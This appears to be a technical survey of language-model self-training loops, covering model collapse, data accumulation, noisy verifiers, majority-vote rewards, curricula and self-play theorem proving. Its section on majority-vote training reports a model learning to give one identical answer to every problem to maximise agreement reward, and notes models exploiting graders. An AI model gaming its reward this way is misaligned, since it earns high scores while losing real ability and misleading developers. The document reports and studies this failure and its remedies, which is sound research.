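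Rare outputs disappear by chance during sampling. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, the phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing in the training set. A model that copies its training data exactly will then never produce it, and neither will its successors. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with exact copying and a fixed sample size, this loop ends with a model that always gives the same output.

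Their language-model experiment had less dramatic results. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less accurately and produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some odd text that it would never have produced. When each round's training data included a random 10% of the original data, accuracy fell only slightly.

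### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They compared two loops in linear regression, where a model learns one weight for each of d input features from T noisy examples. Each model then generates labels for the next one, with fresh noise of variance σ². In one loop the new examples replace the old ones, and in the other they accumulate alongside them. The expected error of the n-th model, counting the one trained on real data as the first, is

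**with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n**

**with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)**

An earlier paper had already proved the result for replacement. With replacement, each model has its predecessor's error plus a new error of the same size. With accumulation, the examples from round i make up only 1/i of the training set, so their noise moves the weights 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the squared error that one round of replacement adds.

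As multiples of the first model's error, the results are:

| Data | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a set of the same size | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replaced by a set n times as large | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Accumulated | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The middle row, which is approximate, shows that a larger training set alone doesn't explain the benefit. With purely synthetic data, the error grows slowly but without limit, even when there are as many examples as in the accumulating loop.

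Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Each generation got worse at predicting the original stories when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but the error stayed the same or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here means data from outside the loop. For images of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses still vanished.

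For an amplify-then-distill loop, keeping old data limits the damage but doesn't supply a gain.

### What later work settled

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the π²/6 limit holds beyond regression, for a large family of standard statistical models. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the regression result by proving it for individual runs, not just on average. Collapse is certain when new data replaces the old, and accumulating data prevents it with probability one.

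However, accumulating data doesn't protect every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs artificial cases in which the first fit to real data is excellent, but the second fit, made after adding an equal number of synthetic examples, has a fixed chance of failing badly.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse a loop that accumulates data and receives some new real data each round, with no labels showing which examples are real. The model is a multivariate bell curve. Each round's new real examples make up some share of the whole training set, and the model converges to the truth exactly when the sum of these shares over all rounds is infinite.

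With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the training set. If 1% of every batch is real, the real data added in round t is about 0.01/t of the set. The sum of these shares over all rounds grows without limit, so even 1% is enough for the error to shrink towards zero. If the real fraction of each batch instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

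Convergence can be extremely slow, though. Turgeman and Tirer prove that convergence is as fast as possible only while less than half of each batch is synthetic. Their recursion implies that with 90% synthetic data, the squared error after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−0.2), so reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

Whether a model collapses also depends on where its synthetic data comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model gets its own data only from stable sources.

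Some of the remaining disagreement is about the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Both groups agreed about the curve, which shows that the loop degraded and then converged at a worse level.

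### A verifier that makes mistakes

Selection can turn such a loop into one that improves, even if the verifier is often wrong. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. The verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate u. Out of all answers, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)u is wrong and accepted. If the next model copies the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy is

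**new accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)u)**

Dividing the accepted right answers by the accepted wrong ones gives the odds of a right answer:

**new odds = old odds × t/u**

Filtering helps if the share of right answers it accepts (t) is greater than the share of wrong answers it accepts (u), has no effect if they are equal, and does harm if t is smaller. If 40% of answers are right (p = 0.4), t = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the accepted right answers make up 36% of all answers and the accepted wrong ones 18%, so accuracy among accepted answers rises to 67%. The odds of a right answer triple, from 2:3 to 2:1. If t and u stay the same, the next two rounds raise accuracy to 86% and 95%, and it approaches 100% with further rounds.

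In practice, t has to exceed u by enough to make up for what is lost in training. In an experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a transformer learned arithmetic from another model's answers. Without verification, it did worse than that model, even with 50 times as many training examples as that model had. It overtook that model when verifier quality reached around 0.6, on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and a perfect verifier scores 1.

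### Errors that the verifier always accepts

The prediction of 100% accuracy fails because t and u are averages over answers, and selection changes the mix of answers. Selection removes the wrong answers that the verifier usually catches from the training data but keeps those the verifier misses.

Take the same example, but let there be two kinds of wrong answer to a question. Of the model's answers, 40% are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 50% are ordinary mistakes, of which it accepts 16%. The last 10% are plausible mistakes that it always accepts. On average it still accepts 30% of wrong answers, so the first round gives the same 67%. With exact copying, the mix then develops like this:

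| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 70% | 58% | 33% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 50% | 15% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible mistakes | 10% | 19% | 23% | 25% | 30% | 42% | 67% |

Accuracy peaks after the second round, falls back to its starting value after 17 rounds, and keeps falling towards zero. The verifier hasn't changed, but by the third round nearly all the remaining mistakes are plausible ones, so its average acceptance rate for wrong answers has risen from 30% to just over 90%, slightly above its rate for right answers.

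The decline depends on the verifier rejecting some right answers. If it accepted all of them, right answers and plausible mistakes would keep their original proportion of four to one, and accuracy would settle at 80%. The verifier's errors would then make the loop converge without degrading. A developer who estimates t and u once, on the original model's answers, can't tell these cases apart. Retesting the verifier on each new model's answers would show u rising.

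### Why the loop converges towards the verifier

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights, called its "knowledge center", and accepts an example if the label is close enough to what that estimate predicts. The next model trains only on accepted examples, and the loop discards all earlier data.

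In the first round, filtering removes examples that are far off, so the new model depends less on the old one's random errors. It also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, which may be wrong. When the verifier is fairly accurate and there is enough synthetic data, the first effect is larger and the model improves.

Every further round multiplies the remaining distance between the model and the verifier's estimate by at most some factor ρ below 1. Let V be the first model's expected squared error and Δ the distance between the verifier's estimate and the truth. If the factor is exactly ρ and synthetic data are plentiful enough to ignore sampling noise, the expected squared error after k rounds is

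**ρ^(2k) × V + (1 − ρ^k)² × Δ²**

The first term is what remains of the model's own error, and the second is what it has taken over from the verifier. With ρ = 0.5:

| V | Δ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.13 | 2.28 | 3.07 | 4 |

The two middle rows use the same verifier. Both models improve in the first round, but over many rounds the weak model improves greatly while the stronger model's error doubles. Whether a verifier is good enough depends on the model it is checking, so it can stop being good enough as the model improves. A stricter verifier changes only how fast the model reaches its endpoint, not where that endpoint is.

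Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then repeatedly retrained it on its own filtered output. A second network, the verifier, scored each generated image for realism, and the generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality got much worse. The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that the generator had never received directly. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

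They also ran 15 rounds of the loop on news summaries with a 135-million-parameter language model. Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with a human-written reference raised the score until it levelled off. Without selection, the score stayed near its starting value. The theorem is about regression, where a single correct set of weights exists, so its comparison with the language model results can only be qualitative.

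The amount of data per round also matters, because the theorem contains a noise term that shrinks only as the number of accepted examples grows. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when each round had the same budget, performance rose and then fell, even with a reward model filtering the data. When the budget grew each round, performance changed more smoothly and mostly rose, though in some cases it also fell under very extensive fine-tuning. In the regression model, the noise would stay constant under a constant budget, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

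### Majority voting as the verifier

When no answer key or outside judge exists, a model can answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. If that answer is right, the vote is a perfect verifier (t = 1, u = 0). If it is wrong, the vote rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones (t = 0, u > 0).

On any single question, rewarding agreement with the majority has the same effect as the sharpening described earlier. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that it drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The model improves on questions where the majority is right, and on the rest it loses the correct answers it used to give occasionally.

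Training can improve the vote itself, contrary to what this account predicts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of TTRL, a method that raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 competition problems. The paper's explanation is that all questions share the same network weights. Each update combines contributions from hundreds of questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels matter only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

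Pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, like the steps of the random walk described earlier. In a batch of 256 questions with equally strong pushes, the total is about 16 times a single push if the directions are unrelated, and 256 times if they are all the same. When each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the update from true labels. Here t = 1 − ε and u = ε, so this factor is t − u, and training still moves the right way, on average, whenever t exceeds u.

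Wilson and colleagues measured how well the update from each kind of reward agrees with the update from true labels. They corrected for the randomness of small batches. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite:

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Wrong labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, the same share flipped according to answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
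| True labels, more flipped according to answer length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Scores from a separate reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Answer length alone | – | −0.42 |

Values slightly above 1 are sampling error. A 20% error rate does not harm the direction when the errors are random, but ruins it when they follow a common rule. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones in all five models tested. The reward model's preferences recur from question to question, so its small deviation (0.98) is more worrying over a long run than it looks.

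Majority-vote training even corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard test problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, although the model never trained on them. On all 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with true labels raised it to 84.5%, and doubling the batch didn't close the gap.

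One possible reason is that errors build up over successive updates. Over nine steps, the total error grew slightly faster than a random walk would, which suggests that the errors tended slightly in the same direction. The runs were also short. Wilson and colleagues exclude from their analysis the steps after about step 15, when the variety of the majority-vote model's output rises sharply.

### Rewarding agreement until the answers are useless

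Majority-vote training can fail in longer runs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without labels. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. With two of the three training sets, accuracy on other competitions roughly doubled and matched the peak accuracy from training with true labels.

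The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. On these, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with true labels, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when training on the easier MATH problems continued for more than two passes.

The model had learned to earn more reward by giving every problem the same answer than by solving them. If 60% of its answers to a typical problem agree, its average reward is 0.6. If it answers "1" to every problem, all its answers agree and it earns the full reward of 1. With true labels, the same behaviour would earn almost nothing. After the collapse, the outputs were essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, this error has the same direction on every question, so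 a larger batch can't average it out.

The reward jumped at about the same time as accuracy began to fall, and so did the divergence between the model's word probabilities and those of the original model. A developer can monitor both without labels, but they give little advance warning. The reward also rises during successful training, so only the suddenness of its jump indicates a problem.

The size of the training set may affect whether a model learns to give the same answer to every problem. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, accuracy levelled off and stayed high. Once the model settled on one answer for each problem, every answer earned the same reward, so there was nothing left to learn from. They suggest that a constant supply of new problems keeps pushing the model to make its answers agree, and that giving a single answer to everything is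 an easy way to do this.

The 2026 evidence indicates that this failure is common. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards, majority voting and the model's own confidence, on several models and subjects. Under prolonged training, every model became unstable except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and that model stayed stable only with majority voting on mathematics. When its confidence was rewarded instead, it collapsed after about 200 steps. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions with majority voting, the reward spiked and performance then fell, as it had on DAPO. With confidence as the reward, its training broke down completely.

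Some vote-based training makes a model worse without an obvious collapse. Wu and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3, including CANON, which builds its training targets from votes. CANON left average accuracy 1.4 to 2.0 points below the original model's at all three model sizes.

The abilities a model loses depend on which grader it exploits. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training can teach a model to put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box while its reasoning stays largely orderly. Scores on coding and general knowledge barely changed after this collapse. Rewards for confidence affected other tasks differently because they concentrate the model's probability on very few words. Tests in other subjects can therefore fail to detect that a model has become useless in the subject it was trained on.

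### Which remedies helped?

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of the problems, labelled with true answers. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same point, so a small labelled sample was enough to keep most of the gain, though stopping early doesn't make further gains possible.

They also froze the labels, using the original model's votes on each problem throughout training. With fixed labels, a model can't increase its reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Training remained stable, and performance was about the same as with updated votes. This resembles the stable data source in the work on networks of models. However, Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's votes, although nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced far less of the update that true labels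 would have produced. Freezing the labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce learning, though the two experiments are too different to show by how much.

For the third remedy, Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they identified without labels as those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. Training did not collapse over three passes through this subset, and accuracy roughly matched that of training on the full set with true labels. This is probably because the majority answer is more often right on easy problems, and because solving them is easier than switching to a shortcut. But the reward still depends only on agreement, and they describe the effect as a delay in the exploitation.

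## What keeps gains coming after the first plateau?

The useful training problems are those the model solves some of the time. Training only on easy problems can delay a collapse, but the model soon has nothing more to learn from them. On problems that are much too hard, it produces no correct answers to train on. A fixed set runs out of useful problems as the model improves.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) shows how badly a loop can stall when few of the model's new proofs are correct. The language model had proved about 11% of a large collection of mathematical statements. It then attempted 2.5 million proofs of the remaining 79,000 statements, and 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000. Retraining on so few proofs had almost no effect.

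A loop can keep improving after the first plateau if each round adds new problems that the improved model can only just solve, or information the model didn't have, such as a proof checker's error messages or the results of an agent's actions. Much of this may come from outside the loop, so where the problems, answers and checks come from matters as much as the final score.

### When does an easy-to-hard order help?

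Liu, Dong and colleagues use a map F to bound accuracy after a round on one kind of question, and they extend it to L levels of difficulty. In the easy-to-hard loop, the first round trains on n questions from the easiest level, and each later round trains on n questions from the next level up. The comparison loop trains on n questions from an even mixture of all levels in every round. Both loops run for L rounds and are tested on the same mixture.

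Liu, Dong and colleagues assume that accuracy on level i exceeds accuracy on level i + 1 by a factor between ((i + 1)/i)^β′ and ((i + 1)/i)^β. If both exponents are about 0.25, accuracy on level 2 is 16% lower than on level 1, and accuracy on level 3 is another 10% lower. If x is the guaranteed accuracy on the level the model has just trained on, the guarantee after training on the next level is

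**H(x) = 1 − γ − A / (c × √(n(ax − s)))**

This is F with one added factor, a = (i/(i + 1))^β, which converts accuracy on level i into accuracy on level i + 1 before training on that level. Because a is below 1, fewer answers pass the verifier than if the level had stayed the same. In the first round, however, a is above 1 because the easiest level is easier than the mixture. After the last round, another factor above 1 converts accuracy on the hardest level back into accuracy on the mixture.

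The advantage comes mainly from this last conversion. With enough questions, a round guarantees accuracy somewhat below 1 − γ on whatever level it uses. Reaching that accuracy on the hardest level implies even higher accuracy on the easier levels.

For example, take three levels with both exponents at 0.25, γ = 0.2, s = 0 and A/(c√n) = 0.1. The formulas guarantee the following average accuracy after three rounds:

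| Starting accuracy | Fixed mixture | Hardest level only | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65.4% | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| 40% | 67.8% | 77.4% | 76.6% |

The weak model benefits from starting with easy questions because it gets more of them right and so has more to train on. The stronger model could start with the hardest level. Theorem 5.2 compares easy-to-hard training only with the fixed mixture, so it doesn't prove that the advantage always comes from the order itself.

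The theorem requires a starting accuracy within a certain range and a large enough number of questions. As that number falls towards a critical value, the range of starting accuracies with a proven advantage shrinks abruptly. The steps in difficulty also have to be moderate. If they are too small, the hardest level is barely harder than the mixture, and if they are too large, the model answers too few questions correctly after each step.

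The theorem assumes that accuracy differs between levels by at least a fixed ratio. This assumption fails near 100% accuracy, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly has about the same accuracy on every level.

### What the curriculum experiments found

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the easy-to-hard order on their shortest-path task, again with the small Llama model. As the steps in difficulty grew, its advantage over the mixture first increased and then decreased. The advantage was usually largest with β′ between 0.2 and 0.5, meaning accuracy was 13% to 29% lower on the second level than on the first. For starting accuracies of 35% to 55%, the order usually began to help at about 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

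They also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises with easy, medium and hard versions. They varied how strictly each of three rounds kept to one version. The table gives the difference from the fixed mixture in percentage points, for five of the ten topics they reported:

| Topic | 60% of each round from one version | 87% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | 7.7 | 17.1 | 10.6 |
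| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | 4.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Least common multiple | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Place value | 0.3 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Nearest whole number to a root | 2.5 | −4.4 | −6.6 |

In nine of the ten topics, some mixing beat strict separation. In four, strict separation did worse than the fixed mixture, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learned in earlier rounds. The ten topics probably overstate the usual benefit, since the researchers left out topics where the versions barely differed in difficulty or the order barely affected the result.

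The model wrote all the answers it trained on. The exercises, their division by difficulty and the checking of answers came from outside.

### Learning from slightly longer problems

A loop can sometimes teach a model to solve harder problems without any checker. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on all those answers, right or wrong, along with the earlier data. It eventually added numbers of up to 100 digits with almost no errors.

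Training the model on its own answers to 17-digit sums only teaches it to repeat those answers. But nearly all of them are right, and a model trained on 17-digit sums can also add 18-digit numbers. The gain comes from this ability to go slightly beyond the training data, so the loop needs no search or other resource-intensive amplifier.

The errors have to stay very small, however. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds, and if each round lost 1% of the remaining accuracy, only 43% would be left at the end. On harder tasks, the unfiltered loop failed:

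| Task | Range of the correct starting data | Result without a filter | Filter | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in the usual digit order | 10 digits | Collapse within 10 rounds | Discard answers that are too short | Above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 × 6 digits | Discard short answers and require four of five models to agree | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
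| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | Collapse | Require three models to agree | Success up to 30 steps |

The length filter works because the model's typical mistake on longer problems is to leave out digits or steps. The voters were separately trained models, so their errors were probably less similar than those of several samples from one model. When the models multiplied 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, 31% of their answers were right on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. In the maze task, voting worked about as well as a program that checked the paths.

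Lee and colleagues call the failure an "error avalanche". Mistakes on problems of one length lower accuracy on the next length, so the answers there contain more mistakes. To test how many errors it takes to cause this, they added artificial ones to the training data. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one did more harm than random answers, which fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that errors following a common rule are the harmful ones. The model also tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5. It kept repeating many of the wrong answers it had trained on, but it could still learn longer problems if the wrong answers were few enough.

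The loop could also accelerate. The number of digits the model could handle beyond its training range grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. If a model trained up to length m can always handle lengths up to 1.1m, and each round adds all of those lengths to the training range, the range compounds at 10% per round instead of growing by one digit. In multiplication, a faster schedule reached 10-digit by 10-digit problems in 19 rounds instead of 41.

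Lee and colleagues used true test scores to decide which lengths were within reach, which a loop without correct answers couldn't do. They also supplied the problems, the order of difficulty and the correct starting data. The loop produced every answer beyond the starting range. The tasks suit this method unusually well because the same procedure works at every length, while a harder mathematics problem may require an idea that no easier problem uses.

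### A prover that sets its own exercises

Lee and colleagues could generate longer sums at will, but new theorems worth proving are harder to produce. Dong and Ma therefore had one language model play two roles, a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, is the verifier.

The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result used in that proof), and writes a related statement. The prover then tries to prove it 32 times. The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover proved in one to eight of those attempts, provided the proof uses the lemma. It therefore has to write harder statements as the prover improves. In one example, it started from 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and generalised this to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n of at least 1.

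A conjecturer could also make a statement hard by making it needlessly complicated. To discourage this, Dong and Ma discard the 20% of candidates whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements. They also weight the remaining candidates so that their topics resemble those of the statements still unproved, since the conjecturer might otherwise end up producing only one kind of problem.

After 48 rounds, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements. The best earlier result with expert iteration, which trains only on proofs of the given statements, was 13.2%. That result came from a different model, but progress also slowed when Dong and Ma switched from self-play to expert iteration partway through a run, with the same number of proof attempts per round. It slowed because the prover could prove only a tiny share of the remaining statements, whereas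 it proved at least 47% of the conjectures generated in self-play.

Some statements in LeanWorkbook can't be proved because the automatic translation into Lean lost an assumption. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable. They estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset, so theirs had proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements.

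The loop produced the conjectures and the new proofs, but Lean, the library of human-written proofs used for initial training, and the LeanWorkbook statements came from outside. Those statements served as starting points for conjectures and guided their topics. The base model had also been through expert iteration already. Dong and Ma hope for a method that can improve indefinitely without more data, but the three examples they published, which they selected by hand, are all close variants of given statements and don't show that the conjecturer could reach a new area of mathematics.

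### How self-play can lose its supply of problems

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists two weaknesses of Dong and Ma's method: the conjectures tend to concentrate on certain topics despite varied starting points, and the changing data makes training unstable. Dong and Ma address the instability by periodically retraining the base model on all the correct proofs collected so far. This is a form of data accumulation, and it also restores skills the model had lost.

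*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) studies a much longer run, with more than 230 passes over a fixed set of hard problems. Its method shows the conjecturer the unsolved problems and adds a third role, a guide that rates the quality of each new problem. The conjecturer can still lose its training signal if the solver's attempts lose their variety. A solver that makes the same attempt every time will always succeed or always fail on a given problem, so no problem has the intermediate difficulty that the conjecturer is rewarded for. The choice of training objective for the solver is therefore critical in long runs.

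The same paper fits curves to the share of problems solved and uses them to compare the levels that different methods would eventually reach. So it models even the improved loop as converging, though to a higher share of its target set.

Theory is of limited help here. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that existing analyses of self-play mostly concern opponents, as in board games. A prover and a conjecturer cooperate in different roles, so convergence results for opponents don't carry over directly.

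### New statements and better feedback in formal proof

Developers can also add new statements from outside the loop. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. According to Dong and Ma, it trained on statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematical language and learned to prove them. Goedel-Prover works similarly. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes it as a sequence of provers, each of which learns from the proofs its predecessors found and then attempts more of the translated statements.

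In these systems, Lean checks that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. In Dong and Ma's sample of 20 unproved statements, 4 were mistranslations. A proof of a mistranslated statement is still valid training data for a prover, so translation errors do less harm here than wrong answers do in an ordinary self-training loop. They mainly waste attempts on statements that can't be proved.

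OProver, an open-weight system from 2026, strengthens the amplifier instead. Its model card on AlphaNeural describes a prover that retrieves similar verified proofs from a memory, writes an attempt, runs Lean and uses the error messages to revise it. The model is trained on this whole process. The error messages let it learn from failed proofs, which a plain pass-or-fail check would not. In the developers' tests, this feedback contributed more than any other part of the system.

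With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version proved 93.3% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, and 11.3% of PutnamBench, a benchmark of undergraduate competition problems. Dong and Ma's prover had reached 65.0% on miniF2F and 1.2% on PutnamBench with 3,200 attempts. The systems differ in their base models, training data and use of feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the progress came from repeating the loop.

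### Self-made problems without an exact checker

Other loops apply the same idea outside formal proof. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes coding tasks it can learn from and then solves them, and running the code shows whether an answer is right. R-Zero (2025) instead trains a challenger and a solver together. *Dr. Zero* (2026) explains that this creates a curriculum that improves along with the solver, but that such methods often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools. It therefore trains agents that can search, so they can bring in information that neither role had at the start.

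When a self-made curriculum labels its problems by the solver's majority vote, the labels become less reliable as the challenger gets better at finding hard problems. Suppose each problem has only one possible wrong answer and the solver makes nine independent attempts. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time. If harder problems lower that chance to 55%, the majority is right only 62% of the time.

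In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) use model-generated answers more cautiously. Their model receives only a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question with a worked solution and an answer. It then solves the question and a paraphrase of it from scratch, and the loop keeps the question only if all the answers agree. The loop also discards questions that the student answers the same way in every attempt.

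Self-distillation then gives the worked solution to the teacher but not to the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's recent weights, and training barely helped without this averaging.

Sick and colleagues tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Answering directly, without written reasoning, it scored:

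| Rounds of training | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

Scores plateaued again even with new questions in every round. The small decline after round 7 may be partly chance, since repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points, but nothing suggests that more rounds would have helped. Stopping at the peak requires true test scores, and Sick and colleagues list stopping rules that work without labels as future work.

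The original model already scored 69.9% on MMLU when it could reason before answering. Training raised that score by only 1.2 points, compared with 10.2 points for direct answers, so on this test the loop mostly made existing ability easier to use. The result on GSM8K was more encouraging, since the score with reasoning rose from 72.7% to 80.9%. Sick and colleagues state that the method can only amplify knowledge the model has, and that errors the model makes consistently still enter the training data.

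Using the answers as hints for a teacher made the loop less sensitive to mistakes. With the filters turned off and 75% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%. When the student was trained to imitate the answers instead, the same change lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 33.1%, below that of the original model. However, training with a solution to an unrelated problem also reached 40.2%, so the mostly wrong hints probably added little. The teacher seems to make the loop robust by ignoring bad information rather than correcting it.

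In the same experiments, R-Zero raised the average over three benchmarks by 3.5 points, while the new method raised it by 7.3. Sick and colleagues used their own version of R-Zero for this comparison. The only task-specific outside input to their method was a list of topics, which they chose by hand to match the benchmarks. The model produced all the questions, solutions and checks.

### Moving the lesson to the current point of failure

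An agent can start a task well and then get stuck partway through. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks fixed and changes which part of an attempt the teaching targets. Its method, FrontierSD, looks for the "error frontier", the point in an attempt where the agent moves from steps it performs reliably to steps it hasn't mastered.

To estimate this point, the method picks the five decisions where the agent was most uncertain and samples eight new responses at each. It looks for a decision where the agent now favours a different action from the one it took and at least three of the eight responses agree on that action. If several qualify, it chooses the one with the largest margin.

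The agent reviews what happened next and writes a short rule, such as checking the requested color before choosing a product. This rule is the privileged information for self-distillation. Teaching continues over the following steps as long as the rule noticeably changes the teacher's predictions. Meanwhile, GRPO trains the agent on the outcome of the whole task.

Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop's simulated online shopping, MiniHack's game-like navigation and ScienceWorld's text-based experiments. The success rates are in per cent:

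| | ALFWorld | WebShop | MiniHack | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29.6 | 6.3 | 28.1 | 8.6 |
| GRPO alone | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 41.4 |
| Best earlier method | 82.8 | 73.7 | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| FrontierSD | 93.6 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 45.3 |

FrontierSD's agent succeeded on 91.8% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings, so it had not simply memorised the training tasks. ReSAIL's experiments in the same environment showed that teaching an agent from its own summaries can make it worse after a few cycles. FrontierSD may have avoided this partly because it kept training the agent on real outcomes.

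Most of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from those outcomes, since GRPO alone achieved much of it. Tests on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B give a better estimate of what the teaching added. Without it, overall success on ALFWorld fell from 69.0% to 59.5%. Starting the lesson at a random step gave 63.5%, and starting at the first step gave 66.8%. On WebShop, a random starting point lowered success from 65.8% to 52.2%, so where the lesson started clearly mattered there.

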